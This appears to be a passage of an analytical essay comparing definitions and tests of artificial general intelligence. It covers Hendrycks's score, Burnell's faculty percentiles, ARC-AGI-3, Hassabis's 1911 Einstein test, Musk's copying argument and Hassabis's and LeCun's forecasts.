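The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a license through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". These fixed dates replaced terms that had depended on AGI for seven years. The announcement didn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

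### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed it by applying factor analysis, the technique behind the g factor, to a century of test results. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
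| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

An ordinary adult would probably fall short of 100 too. The sample questions include a calculus problem and a question about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, which is more than having a college degree. But most adults would easily beat GPT-5 at storing long-term memories, such as recalling an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day, which is one of the sample tasks.

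GPT-5 is now several generations old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, so it is unclear how close current models come to 100. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so even a model that is far better at mathematics couldn't score higher in that area.

A total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose system A scores 90 percent in each of ten areas, while system B scores 100 percent in nine of them and zero at storing long-term memories. Both score 90 percent overall. System A falls slightly short in every area, but system B can't remember what anyone told it yesterday, so it could hardly hold a job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another.

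A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would separate the two systems, giving 90 for A and 0 for B. But it is too sensitive to very low scores. If B improved from 0 to 1 percent at storing memories, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 63, although its memory would still be almost useless. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example like system B and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

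Another difficulty is deciding what counts as memory. A model can make up for poor long-term storage by keeping a huge amount of text in its context window or by searching through files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. They have a point, since rereading everything is inefficient and may not work reliably for projects that last weeks. But people also rely on written records, and a doctor who consults a patient's notes can still have real medical skill. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a related gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a prompt or has to act on its own.

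### Comparing systems with a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, use ten faculties instead of a single score. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

They propose giving the same tests to a system and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms. These results would immediately show a weakness like B's.

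Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median person in any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system in the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at everything tested, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

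Half of all adults are above the median in any one faculty, but fewer are above it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 would be. The faculties are probably related, though, as the correlations behind the g factor suggest. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one adult in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Under the same assumptions, about one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

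So most adults would fail the middle standard. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence", but by that reasoning most humans can't match it either. The standard describes a composite person with no weak spots, which is a sensible target for a machine that might have to do anyone's job but a poor description of any particular adult. Hassabis's own test, whether an AI could make a discovery like Einstein's, is harder still.

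Nobody has published a full profile of a real model, and Burnell and colleagues plotted only hypothetical profiles. They say good tests are especially scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

The framework treats tools differently from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people use the whole system anyway. They admit that this can make a test invalid, since a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

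### Learning a game without instructions

Chollet's definition comes closest to LeCun's emphasis on learning. In simplified form, his formula gives a higher score for tasks less like what a system has already seen, then divides by the system's built-in knowledge plus its experience of the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90, their totals are 20 and 100, so the first scores five times as high. A laptop that downloads the chess program Stockfish scores practically zero, because the program already contains the skill.

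The exact quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate, so researchers have to test the idea indirectly. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win. Players need only the kind of basic knowledge that Spelke finds in infants, such as what an object is. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it takes.

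ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 percent when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With these memory features, it scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting.

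Memory therefore made a larger difference than extra reasoning. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with notes alone, but the higher score seems closer to a fair comparison with people. Although the human players had no scratch pad, they kept their train of thought between moves.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Astra, with its memory features and at the highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels. The median excludes people who gave up, so if anything the comparison favors the humans.

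ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, but an adult who tried every game would probably fail some. Ten people attempted each game, and it qualified if at least two of them solved it, according to a passage, apparently from ARC Prize, that brianpeiris posted on a forum. Astra may now be better at this test than most of the people whose results set its standard.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached it. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The test also differs from Chollet's formula because it counts what a player does in the game but not the vast training Astra had beforehand. If anyone could calculate the full formula, that training might give Astra a much lower score.

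The result is still awkward for LeCun because ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to the speed of learning that he wants the field to focus on, and a general-purpose model from OpenAI nearly reached the maximum score. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which sequence of actions would work. That is a simple world model, although a grid game is much easier to model than a kitchen.

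### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, gives the main steps:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. No individual human knows everything or can do every mental task.
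3. General intelligence therefore requires good performance across many areas, but not perfection or universal mastery.
4. Current language models perform well across many areas, including conversation, olympiad mathematics and doctoral-level problems in several fields.

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models have general intelligence if individual people do.

LeCun accepts the second step and rejects the first. He agrees with Chen's group that nobody is universal, but he concludes from this that people aren't general. Chen's group concludes instead that generality doesn't require universality. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran quotes the group setting aside a view like his, that even humans lack general intelligence, as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". LeCun and Hassabis had argued publicly about that view six weeks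 earlier.

Chen's group is right that machines shouldn't be held to a standard that no person could meet. But human imperfection excuses a machine only for lacking abilities that some people also lack, such as playing the violin or doing algebra, and not for lacking one that nearly everyone has, such as remembering yesterday. GPT-5's zero for storing memories was a gap of the latter kind. How serious that gap is in newer systems depends largely on whether notes and files count as memory.

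They also disagree with Chollet and LeCun about learning. In a passage quoted by another Daily Nous reader, they compare two chess masters, one of whom took ten years to reach a level that the other reached in one. They say that both are equally good players, so a model that needs far more data than a child isn't necessarily less intelligent. The two are equally skilled at chess, but an employer who needed someone to learn a new job quickly would prefer the one who learned faster.

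In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen's group of lowering the standard. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations. Scores on well-known tests can't establish this, they argue, because developers can train models for the tests. In an experiment they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident answers when people withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

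Their worry about familiar tests was reasonable, but it applies less to ARC-AGI-3, where the games are new to the player. They also played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as rapid recombinations of known techniques, and AI's progress in mathematics since then has made that view hard to defend. The point about misplaced confidence is stronger, because people who rely on a system need to know when its answers are guesses. Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had already endorsed a definition that GPT-5 did not meet.

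Vannacci (2026) also replied in *Nature*, arguing in *AI and the human mind* that people have to infer intelligence from human behavior because they don't fully understand how the mind produces it. Engineers know that language models work by predicting tokens, so in his view nobody needs to suppose that the models are intelligent. But explaining how something works doesn't show that it isn't intelligent. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained every human thought in terms of neurons. Knowing what a model was trained to predict also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem.

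The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection on Daily Nous. With a table listing a good reply to every possible message, a machine would seem intelligent while only looking up answers. No such table could exist, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 5 × 10^147 messages of 100 characters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin knows this but says the example still shows that behavior can't be the definition of intelligence. He is right about the definition, but behavior can still be good evidence of intelligence. A machine of realistic size that replies well to almost anything must be doing something other than looking up stored replies.

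Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered the *Nature* article within weeks. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, as a reminder that language alone isn't enough for intelligence. It is the only test discussed here that almost any adult would pass. But Chen's group had pointed out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Hawking couldn't have made the coffee for most of his adult life, so passing the test can't be a requirement for general intelligence.

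Chen's group has a good case if "general" means the opposite of "narrow", as it did for Legg and Goertzel when they chose the name "AGI". *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the group for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The switch matters because many people now use "AGI" in a more demanding sense. A model can be general in the older sense without meeting any of the definitions in the table.

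### Do human-centered definitions contradict themselves?

Goldfeder and colleagues reject all of the definitions they examine. They give one main reason for each, though they say that some fail in several ways:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Inconsistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Hassabis: "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Inconsistent | Covers only human tasks, and only mental ones |
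| Chollet | Inconsistent | He calls human thinking general only "in a limited sense" |
| Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, from 2023 | Not feasible | Finite resources don't allow high performance on so many tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | Not feasible | The same, for all computable environments |
| OpenAI | Not assessable | The list of tasks to test keeps growing |

Their table lists OpenAI's definition twice. In the first entry, they credit it to the DeepMind paper on levels of AGI and call it inconsistent, because economically valuable work is only a subset of all tasks.

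The verdict on OpenAI's definition is fair, as the trouble with the Microsoft contract shows, but the verdict on DeepMind's levels is less convincing. DeepMind's levels require good performance on a wide range of tasks. Todd explains that a "competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult and an "expert" one the 90th percentile. Finite resources don't rule out such a system, because the range of tasks is wide but not infinite.

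The charge that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is inconsistent fails. A definition contradicts itself only if nothing could satisfy all of its conditions at once, and nothing in this one prevents a machine from scoring 100. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, which LeCun thinks is false. If he is right, they are wrong about humans, but their definition still doesn't contradict itself.

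Words often acquire technical meanings that conflict with their older ones. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", yet physicists have been splitting atoms for about a century without contradicting themselves. Chollet's phrase is also consistent, because stating the limits of a property describes it more precisely.

Goldfeder and colleagues' better objection is that a human standard is too narrow. A test based on human abilities can show whether a machine has caught up with people, but not how far it has surpassed them. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, for example, a model that does well on school and college problems gets the same 10 points in mathematics as one that can solve problems no mathematician has solved. Burnell and colleagues accept that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by lidar (which measures distances with laser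 light), and that future versions of their framework will have to include them.

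## AGI and superintelligence: where Musk agreed with Hassabis and where he did not

When Musk wrote "Demis is right", he didn't say which of Hassabis's claims he meant. At a minimum, he must have thought that general intelligence exists, contrary to LeCun, and that human brains are general even though they can't do everything. Analytics Insight's *AGI Debate Heats Up as Hassabis, LeCun Clash and Musk Weigh In* reports his support right after Hassabis's sentence about Turing machines, as if he had endorsed that sentence in particular. If he did, he endorsed too strong a claim, because no program can learn everything computable from examples. But he may have accepted Hassabis's conclusion without accepting every argument for it.

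Hassabis's post also didn't say how capable a machine must be to count as AGI. Early in 2026, Musk disagreed with Hassabis about that, which he could do while still agreeing with everything in the post.

By then they already disagreed about how far AI had come. At Davos in January, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), Hassabis called Musk's talk of the singularity very premature. The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and begins to improve itself. At the end of the month, Musk replied "Yeah" to someone who had posted "We're in the singularity" in response to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (Fortune, 2026).

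### Musk's quarrel with LeCun and his forecasts

Musk had reasons to side against LeCun that were unrelated to the dispute over general intelligence. In May 2024 LeCun mocked Musk's appeal for researchers to join xAI, and Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the previous five years. LeCun pointed to his published papers, and the two then argued about whether unpublished research counts as science. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought LeCun was confusing publication with discovery, but agreed with him that Musk was damaging his own legacy with politics, conspiracy theories and hype.

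xAI also competed with both men's employers. By February 2026 it belonged to SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 17, 2026* (2026). Musk has said that Tesla will be among the first companies to reach AGI too, and probably the first to put it in a humanoid robot.

Musk has used the term AGI in very different ways. In his early 2024 complaint against OpenAI, he described AGI as a general-purpose system and argued that OpenAI had already achieved it with GPT-4. But Molla notes in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* that Musk typically means technology smarter than the smartest human, which GPT-4 clearly wasn't.

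In April 2024, a few weeks after filing the lawsuit, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, or within two years. Fortune (2024) noted that he had previously expected full AGI in 2029 and that his forecasts are often premature. Both of the newer deadlines have passed, though the 2029 forecast could still prove right. Musk doesn't seem to think his 2024 prediction came true, since he later said, according to NDTV, that AI "unequivocally smarter than humans in every way" was probably no more than a year or two away.

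### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Hassabis proposed his test on 17 February 2026 at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, when the moderator asked what ability would make him say "That's AGI!" According to IISc's transcript, *Fireside Chat*, he suggested training a system with a knowledge cutoff of "say 1911" and seeing whether it could "come up with general relativity like Einstein did". He called this a true test of "a full AGI system" and thought one was still a few years away.

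Some reports of the proposal give a different year or name special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The transcript mistakenly dates general relativity to 1950 instead of 1915. Hassabis had used relativity as an example in earlier interviews without giving a cutoff year.

The cutoff year makes a large difference to the difficulty. By the end of 1911, a well-read physicist could know special relativity, in which the speed of light is the same for everyone moving at a constant speed, and Einstein's argument that a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration. Nobody had yet proposed a theory in which matter curves space and time, with equations for the amount of curvature. A system with a cutoff of 1900 would have to work out special relativity first.

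An examiner could check the result numerically. In a 1911 paper, Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The finished theory gives about twice as much. It also accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers had measured but couldn't explain. A system that derived the larger deflection and Mercury's drift from a few general principles would have made a strong start, whatever notation it used.

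### The best human or a typical one?

Hassabis's reasoning goes like this:

1. An AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have.
2. Einstein, a human, worked out general relativity from what people knew in 1911.
3. An AGI with the same knowledge should therefore be able to work it out too.

The phrase "abilities that humans have" could mean what people typically can do or what at least one person has done. Hassabis means the second. He said an AGI would need to be capable of "all the things humans can do with this brain architecture", and he treats Einstein's achievement as evidence of what that architecture allows.

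If one person's achievement is enough to set the standard, an AGI must also compose like Mozart and play chess like Carlsen. No human has done all of this. A machine that did would be more capable overall than any person who has lived, even if it never beat the best human at any single task.

The other reading sets a much lower standard. Nearly two billion people were alive in 1911, and one of them came up with general relativity. Gunnar Nordström, a very able physicist working on the same problem, published a different theory of gravity in 1913. It was mathematically respectable, but it predicted that starlight wouldn't bend. A machine that produced Nordström's theory would fail Hassabis's test, even though it had outperformed almost every physicist of the time.

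The test also fits poorly with Hassabis's statement in January that "general" meant general learning. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, and few of them could have invented it. Their success is better evidence against LeCun than Einstein's, because it shows that many people can master a subject about as remote from hunting and gathering as any. An easier test would be to train a system on the knowledge of 1911, give it a textbook on general relativity and see whether it could solve the exercises.

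In a December post, Hassabis had described human brains, not just Einstein's, as "extremely general". If that is right, a machine could be general without being a genius. On this point, Musk's objection is more consistent with the post than Hassabis's own test is.

Google DeepMind's terms could settle much of this disagreement. The Decoder reports that in December Legg used "minimal AGI" for agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks. Hassabis's "full AGI" can then mean a system that matches the best human minds, and "superintelligence" one that goes well beyond them.

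### Does copying turn human ability into superhuman ability?

Musk objected that Hassabis was describing superintelligence. His argument also has a few steps:

1. A system that passed the test would be as capable as the greatest human scientists.
2. Its owners could run millions of copies.
3. Millions of such scientists would be vastly superhuman as a group.
4. The test is therefore a test for superintelligence, not AGI.

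The second step depends on how much computing power each copy needs, but developers already run many copies of their models at once. The idea is familiar in the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Programmable Mutter calls genius-as-a-service.

The group could do more if the copies' work differed. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of making some discovery within a year. If a thousand copies work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.996 percent. If they all follow the same line of thought and make the same mistakes, the chance is still 1 percent. For real copies it would be in between, since their owners could give them different problems, data and instructions.

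Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a one-year project consists of steps that each depend on the last, a million copies can't finish it in less than about five weeks. Physics has an even firmer limit, because many theories need experiments to test them. Astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse to measure how much the Sun bends starlight, no matter how many physicists were working on the problem.

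Even so, Musk is surely right that millions of Einsteins would outdo any group of scientists in history. They could work on every open problem in physics at once, and each could read the others' results immediately.

But this doesn't show that one copy is superintelligent. A large company can design an airliner, which no single employee could do, but that doesn't mean each employee has superhuman intelligence. Musk's argument supports only what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called "collective" superintelligence, which comes from many minds working together. It doesn't support what Bostrom called "quality" superintelligence, which belongs to a mind that is itself much better than a human one.

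The copying argument also proves more than Musk needs. Software that could do any ordinary office job could be copied a million times too, creating an organization larger than almost any company. If copying turns every human-level system into superintelligence, AGI, however defined, would last only until the copies were running. Musk could reply that average minds don't add up in the same way, since hundreds of millions of them didn't produce general relativity. That is reasonable, and it means that the ability of each copy matters as well as the number.

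His objection also fits poorly with his own use of "AGI". If AGI means AI smarter than the smartest human, a machine that only equaled Einstein would fall just short of AGI, and it could hardly be superintelligent.

Musk's argument shows a practical problem with Hassabis's standard. Millions of copies of a system could do most people's jobs for years before the system could discover anything like general relativity. Anyone who waited for it to pass that test before calling it AGI would do so only after most of its effects had occurred.

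### How to run the test

In *The Einstein Test* (2025), psychiatrist David Benrimoh and his colleagues Mikus and Rosenfeld proposed nearly the same test a year before Hassabis. They treat passing it as a sign that a system could become superintelligent, which partly supports Musk's classification. But they say only that a machine that passed would have matched the best human thinkers and so might be able to surpass them.

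In their version, a committee reviews how the developers plan to train the system before revealing which discovery the system must reproduce. The system trains on everything known before the discovery. It then receives the questions that puzzled scientists at the time, and can request the results of experiments they could have done. It may also give up, which Benrimoh and colleagues think is essential because a system without this option might never stop trying. They also want the questions to give no hint that a specific answer exists, so that the system can conclude that there is none.

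Writing the questions is difficult. The computer scientist Pavel Panchekha argues that scientists working before discoveries such as calculus, evolution or special relativity couldn't have written a prompt that would lead a language model to them. Asking "Could gravity be a property of space?" would give away much of general relativity.

Examiners also have to stop the system from guessing. Otherwise it could produce a million theories and leave people who already know the right one to pick it out. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that novel ideas are easy to produce and that judging which are worth pursuing is harder. A fair test would therefore let the system submit only one theory.

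The most serious practical problem is leakage, when later knowledge gets into the training data. A library may date a reprint by its first edition, even if it has a modern introduction. Developers also usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on conversations written today by people or other models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *A Language Model from 1913* by restricting the answers in that stage to vocabulary from historical documents. They trained their model on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. If even one token in a million came from later, the data would contain 54,000 later tokens, enough for a short popular book on relativity.

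### What happened when people tried it

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. It mostly failed, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), who summarizes a report in *Nature* in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in separate packets, but the model didn't develop it. Its answers usually imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

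Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment. This would be legitimate with a cutoff of 1911, because Einstein had published the idea by then, but it was a large hint with a cutoff of 1900.

The failure is weak evidence about the best current systems. Hla's models have 3.29 billion parameters, and one of them can take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. According to the same page, the standard version's training data included some text from after 1900, so Hla trained another version without it. A later version, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers.

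A much larger model might not help, because there isn't enough old text to train it on. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 280 times as many as Luo and colleagues collected. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several such historical models, including the Ranke-4B family, which used 80 billion tokens, still very few by modern standards. The test therefore measures how well a system learns from limited data as well as how inventive it is. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail the test for lack of data and still make great discoveries with today's knowledge.

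People need far less text, though. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about a billion words in 20 years (about 1.4 billion tokens). Luo and colleagues' model had nearly 40 times as much. Einstein had other advantages, such as being able to see, handle objects and talk with colleagues, but a lack of text can't fully explain a model's failure.

Another team, which included Nick Levine, trained a model with a cutoff of 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If it had predicted a later discovery, nobody could have ruled out that it had read about the discovery.

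### Could a language model invent the principles?

Tom Zahavy, who works at Hassabis's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, argued three weeks before Hassabis's remark that language models can't pass such a test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a rule from many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a rule to explain something puzzling. Zahavy thinks a language model could derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with the assumptions. Einstein had too little data to find them by induction. Zahavy suggests that world models could supply what language models lack, which is close to LeCun's view.

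"Structurally incapable" is probably too strong. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, according to Zhang Jiaxin. Shalyt and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Fable model later found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. But mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, whereas Einstein had to decide what a theory of gravity should explain and which principles it should obey. Shalyt and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI had yet made a discovery in physics that introduced a successful new principle or mathematical framework.

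They suggest another kind of test that avoids both leakage and the shortage of old books. Researchers could invent a world with its own hidden laws, let the AI observe and experiment, and see whether it finds a simple theory. No training data could contain the answer, and researchers could create as many worlds as they liked.

Mullainathan and colleagues have tried something similar with familiar physics. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but the researchers found that it was using a different wrong law for each system. That model learned only by predicting orbits and couldn't run experiments, so a current AI agent might do much better. Researchers could also give the same artificial worlds to physics students, to compare machines with typical trained people as well as with Einstein.

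## What the dispute means for forecasts of AGI

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how capable a machine must be to count as AGI and on how fast the forecaster expects machines to improve. Two people who expect the same pace of progress can still name different years if one sets a higher standard.

The Remote Labor Index shows how much the standard can matter. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable in November 2026. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) rose about 27-fold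 in a little over a year. If they kept rising at that rate, agents would pass 50 percent in December 2026, 90 percent around the end of August 2027 and 99 percent around June 2028.

Two measurements are far too few to establish a trend, and the last few projects could be much harder than the rest. But even at a constant rate of progress, the forecast dates for "most projects" and "nearly all projects" would be about a year and a half apart.

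LeCun's claim that human intelligence is specialized doesn't imply any date for AGI. The claim is about what to call the human level, and changing the name doesn't change the level. Someone who accepts the claim could expect machines to match people next year or in a century, and so could someone who rejects it. LeCun doubts the industry's forecasts because of his separate belief that large language models are the wrong kind of system.

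### How Hassabis's forecast moved

Hassabis has given a forecast every few months, usually with a list of what AI still lacked:

| When | Forecast | Years it implies | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | "Three to five years" | 2028 to 2030 | Inventing hypotheses, consistent performance |
| January 2026 | 50 percent by the end of the decade, and "five to 10 years" | About 2030, and 2031 to 2036 | Learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, better reasoning and planning, asking new questions |
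| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | Continual learning, memory, consistent reasoning |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | No specific list |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 | Consistent thinking, original ideas |

The forecast from early 2025 appears in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a skeptical forum post. Hassabis had just said AI could play Go at world champion level but couldn't have invented the game. The writer found it remarkable that Hassabis still expected AGI so soon.

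Both January forecasts come from Davos. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator reminds Hassabis that he had given AGI a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade, and Hassabis says he is still on about the same timeline. The longer range and most of the list of gaps come from Kahn (2026), *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. The two forecasts don't fit together very well, because a range of "five to 10 years" from January 2026 starts in January 2031, and the first forecast gives AGI an even chance of arriving before then.

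澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports the April forecast and Hassabis's view that computing power was then the biggest bottleneck. The May forecast comes from a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published.

The latest forecast comes from an October interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis had shortened his estimate for AGI to two or three years, and InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) describes what he thought current models still lacked.

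Hassabis's estimate grew longer and then returned to roughly where it had been in early 2025, when his forecast already covered 2028 and 2029. Much of the coverage presented the latest forecast as a large change. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) compared it with his December 2025 forecast of five to ten years, from which it had shortened by several years in ten months.

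Hassabis's list of missing abilities changed less than his dates. The ability to come up with original ideas was on the list at the beginning and was still there in October 2026. So his standard for AGI seems to have stayed much the same while he changed his mind about the pace of progress. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), his reason in May was that AI agents had started to work and he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path. At Davos he had thought AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and it isn't clear whether he thinks they have since happened.

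Hassabis also gave no probability for "two to three years," so the forecast is hard to compare with the one from January. If he means AGI has an even chance of arriving by late 2029, his date is now about a year earlier. If he means it is 90 percent likely by then, he has become far more confident.

### LeCun's forecasts are about methods

LeCun has said much more about which methods will fail to reach human-level AI than about when people will reach it. At Davos he said that language models would never get there. He thought they had done so well "because language is easy", while the physical world is hard. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in May 2026 he suggested current models aren't intelligent at all, since intelligence shows in how someone handles a new problem without training for it.

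According to the Korean news site iNews24, he told an audience in Seoul in October that AI mostly replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He also said that AI will develop gradually, in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. On 30 November the Chinese technology site IT Home reported his view that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

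None of these statements includes a date. LeCun came closest in December 2025, when he called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". Hassabis's latest range begins about ten months after that two-year window ends in December 2027, so LeCun's remark doesn't apply even to Hassabis's shortest recent forecast.

The two men also agreed at Davos that the language models of the day would not be enough for AGI by themselves. But Hassabis rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He told Big Technology that he was sure large foundation models would be a key component of AGI, and that the only question was whether AGI would need anything else.

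A forecast of AGI depends more on whether language models lead to it than on whether human intelligence is general. If Hassabis is right, most of the progress in language models since 2022 is progress toward AGI. If LeCun is right, much of that work will have to be replaced, and forecasts that extend the trend in language models don't track progress toward AGI.

### A four-year-old's 100 terabytes

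One of LeCun's arguments against language models compares their training data with what a small child sees. A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. He says this is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. Reading 20 trillion tokens would take a person nearly 300,000 years at 300 words a minute for eight hours a day.

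A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes of data through sight alone. He rounds this to 100 terabytes, which is also his rounded figure for the text used to train the largest language models.

The comparison finds equal amounts of data, so it can't show that the model has too little. LeCun's argument also depends on sight providing a more useful kind of data than text. He thinks it does, because text covers only a narrow, abstract part of what people know and leaves out most of their understanding of physical cause and effect. He may be right, but counting bytes gives no evidence for this.

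Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's count, a child who looks at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, equivalent to 2.4 billion tokens of text, which would take over 30 years to read. LeCun could reply that most scenes are more interesting than a wall, and that some repetition helps because a learner can only learn what is predictable. Even so, the useful amount could be far below 115 terabytes, and nobody knows how far below.

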